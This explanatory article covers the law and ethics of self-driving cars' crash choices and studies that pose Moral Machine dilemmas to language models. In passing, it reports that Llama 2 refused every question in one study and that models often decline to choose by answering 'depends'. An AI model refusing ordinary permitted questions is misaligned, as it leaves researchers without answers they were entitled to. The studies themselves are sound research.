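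The reason for ignoring the public's views on age is partly constitutional. *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2020) sets out the argument from human dignity, the first principle of Germany's constitution. The state may not reduce a person to an object or an interchangeable quantity, and all people have equal worth. A law that let an algorithm choose between lives could look like official approval of the view that some lives are worth more. Germany's constitutional court applied similar reasoning in 2006, when it struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. A majority in a survey does not affect this argument, because constitutional rights exist partly to protect people from majorities.

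In 2021 Germany turned part of the code into law. Kleemann and Arzt (2021) explain in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that the act was meant to create a legal framework for cars that can drive without human supervision under certain conditions. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires such cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car can't avoid harming one thing or another, the system must consider the importance of each and give human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh them by personal features.

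This provision does not mention the number of people at risk, and, as the research on equal treatment found, forbidding certain reasons does not tell a car what to do. It is also unclear how the ban applies to estimates of harm. Suppose a car must hit either a 30-year-old, who would have a 20% chance of dying, or an 80-year-old, who would have a 40% chance. A car that minimised expected deaths would steer towards the younger person. It would use age only to predict injury, not to value one life above the other, but the younger person would still be in more danger because of a personal feature.

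The European Commission's expert group was chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, who co-wrote the Moral Machine study. It based its 20 recommendations on the EU's treaties and Charter of Fundamental Rights rather than on a ranking of victims by popularity (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*). The group accepts that it may be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. It considers the car's behaviour ethical if it follows from the way the car continually distributes risk, provided that the aim is to improve safety and make kinds of road users more equal.

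Later law has moved towards the German position. In 2022 the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, banned weighting lives by personal characteristics in almost the same words. It also forbids a car to prioritise its occupants' lives over those of people outside it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 instead calls for safety principles under which self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and has no rule on choosing between victims. In 2026 the German parliament's research service still described Germany as an international pioneer in automated driving law.

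The companies have mostly avoided the question. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager told *Car and Driver* that the company's cars would save the people inside. After an outcry, its parent company said that neither programmers nor automated systems had the right to weigh the value of human lives. A Google engineer told *The Guardian* the same year that the answer is almost always to brake hard. The outcry over Mercedes supports Awad and colleagues on one point, that an unpopular rule can embarrass a carmaker even before anyone has died because of it.

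### Language models as Moral Machine players

Since 2023, researchers have also used the data as a standard for judging the moral decisions of language models. In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) gave four models written versions of the dilemmas, up to 50,000 each, and calculated the same nine effects as for human players. The preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to those of the players. Like the players, most of the models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but often more strongly.

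Google's PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving fewer people. When Takemoto asked it to explain why it had saved a smaller group, it often answered that fewer people would die. The model had apparently misread or miscounted the groups, so its result is weak evidence of a preference for smaller ones. Researchers cannot tell from an average effect whether a model holds an unusual value or has made a mistake about the facts.

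bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the comparison to 52 models. GPT-4's effects for humans over pets and for larger groups were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. Updates sometimes changed a model's preferences completely. The effect for sparing lawful pedestrians was 0.7 in the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and close to zero in later versions. One version of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (0.7), and a later one favoured pedestrians just as strongly. A carmaker that relied on such a model could change who was most at risk simply by installing an update.

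For *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), Takemoto tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and about 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The distance between a model and the players combines their differences on the nine effects, much like the Moral Machine team's distance between countries. It falls with size roughly as

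distance ∝ size^(−0.10)

Making a model ten times larger reduces its distance by about 21% (a factor of 10^(−0.10)). Halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Size explains about half of the variation in distance, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to the players. By the published coefficients, reasoning reduces the distance by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters but only about 9% for one with 100 billion. Takemoto acknowledges that the players were mostly from Western countries and that nobody has yet shown that a smaller distance means better moral judgement in practice.

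Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, posed 460 dilemmas to 19 models in each of 107 languages, with the two options in both orders. They worded the questions so that models would rarely decline to choose. They recorded how often each model spared humans, larger groups, women, the young, the fit and people of high status, and measured the distance between these six percentages and the players'. The distance could range from 0 to 2.45. Only three models, all from Meta's Llama family, scored below 0.6, a distance equivalent to a typical difference of about 25 percentage points per attribute.

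For most models, Jin and colleagues found no significant correlation between how many speakers a language has and how well the model matched people in that language. They had expected a worse match in languages with few speakers. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

### What a small distance means

Jin and colleagues attribute GPT-4o Mini's poor score mainly to a lack of diversity in its answers. For instance, it always saved humans over animals, while people did so only most of the time. But people's percentages are below 100% mainly because people disagree with each other. A single model can match these percentages only by giving the less popular answer in some dilemmas.

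The rounded human effects in bin Ahmad and Takemoto's article make it possible to estimate how three imaginary models would score on the six attributes. Players spared the young about 75% of the time, for example, so giving the popular answer every time is 25 percentage points away from the players' figure, and so is tossing a coin. They spared women about 55% of the time, which is 45 points from always saving women but only 5 from tossing a coin. Combining all six differences gives these approximate distances:

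| Imaginary model | Distance from the players |
|---|---|
| Always gives the more popular answer | 0.79 |
| Tosses a coin in every dilemma | 0.53 |
| Saves humans and larger groups, and otherwise tosses a coin | 0.42 |

By this measure, a model that decides every case by coin toss, even whether to save a person or a cat, is closer to the public than one that always sides with the majority. It would also have scored better than at least 16 of the 19 models that Jin and colleagues tested. The last model in the table scores better still, and Germany's code might well permit its behaviour. To get a perfect score of zero, a model would have to favour people by age, gender, fitness and status, which German law forbids a car to do.

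Whether the measure is suitable therefore depends on how the model will be used. If a company wants a model to simulate a thousand survey respondents, the model should reproduce their disagreements, and the distance is a sensible test. If the model is to make decisions, matching the percentages means that it will sometimes go against the majority, at random. A regulator should be wary of using these distances to decide whether a model is safe to deploy, although Takemoto suggests they could help with that decision.

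### How the question changes a model's answers

The wording of the question affects models at least as much as it affects people. Vida, Damken and Lauscher, in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), used the Moral Machine's original descriptions and found that GPT-3.5's answers favored saving fewer characters, whereas Takemoto had found the opposite. Vida and colleagues suspect that the results differed because Takemoto asked which case was "better for autonomous driving", but they did not test this. Llama 2 refused to answer any of their questions, although Takemoto had obtained usable answers from a version of it about 80% of the time.

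Forced choice causes the same problem with AI models as with human respondents. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When a model had to pick one of two values every time, the two rankings often had little in common. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2. Letting it answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons raised the correlation to about 0.7, apparently because its weakest preferences no longer counted.

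When Mahajan and colleagues offered the same answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because the models declined to choose so often that few decisions were left to rank. Dickerson and colleagues had found that models rarely chose to toss a coin between kidney patients. The two results are compatible if models answer "depends" more readily than they choose a coin toss. But one test is not enough to call models decisive or hesitant.

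Choi and colleagues also gave models their dilemmas with the two added options. The models often chose the compromise, which changed the values their decisions seemed to favour. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found that models also answer differently when asked what would be right, what a person would do, or what they themselves would decide. Moral Machine players were asked what a car should do, so a fair comparison has to ask models the same question.

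### Whether a dilemma can have a correct answer

Researchers usually test a computer program with a benchmark, a set of problems and a way of scoring the answers. For example, a program that recognises images gets a point for labelling a photograph of a cat as a cat. LaCroix argues that a moral dilemma cannot serve as a benchmark because it has no correct answer to score against.

When people judge two similar cases differently, such as diverting the trolley and pushing a man off a bridge, philosophers change one detail at a time to find out which one causes the difference, then look for a principle that explains it. According to LaCroix, the conclusion always has the form "if your intuitions are like this, then here is what explains them", so it never establishes that diverting the trolley is right. On this argument, scoring a machine by its agreement with the common answer is a mistake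 because dilemmas are a tool for examining moral views, and the answers to them are not a list of moral facts.

LaCroix argues that a high score on the Moral Machine data shows only that a program agrees with a group of people on average. If researchers forget this and their field accepts such a score as the measure of ethics, a company could advertise its car as ethical because it does well on a set of trolley problems. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) goes further, arguing that a useful ethics benchmark would need data on which decision is in fact morally correct.

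LaCroix considers the reply that, if there are no moral facts, agreement with public opinion may be the closest thing to ethical behaviour that anyone can measure. LaCroix accepts this but thinks it misses the point, because researchers often present their results as if they had measured something more. The objection therefore does not apply to a paper that reports the distance between a model's choices and those of the Moral Machine's players, and describes it as no more than that. Jin and colleagues are careful to state that their data describe human responses and do not prescribe how a system should act.

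The claim that dilemmas never have a correct answer may also be too strong for many of the Moral Machine's cases. If a car must kill either a pregnant woman or a cat, few people doubt that it should spare the woman. A machine that gets such cases wrong clearly has a fault, though getting them right does not show that it is ethical. Agreement with the public is least informative in close cases, where a model may have good reasons to disagree with the majority.

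Engineers also have a practical reason to keep using simulated dilemmas. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), Vivek Nallur calls them the most popular way to evaluate ethical machines and expects their use to continue until someone proposes another objective test. But the lack of an alternative does not justify using them, since a bad measure of ethics can be worse than none if it leads people to trust a machine.

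One alternative is to test whether a model's judgements are consistent, which can be done without knowing the right answers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) has models choose between military targets whose destruction would violate different moral principles, such as fairness. If a model ranks fairness above loyalty and loyalty above purity, it should also rank fairness above purity. A model that fails this test has no stable order of priorities, so the paper urges researchers to check that a model has such an order before asking whether it agrees with people. Passing the test would not show that a model's priorities are good, because a model could consistently rank executives above homeless people.
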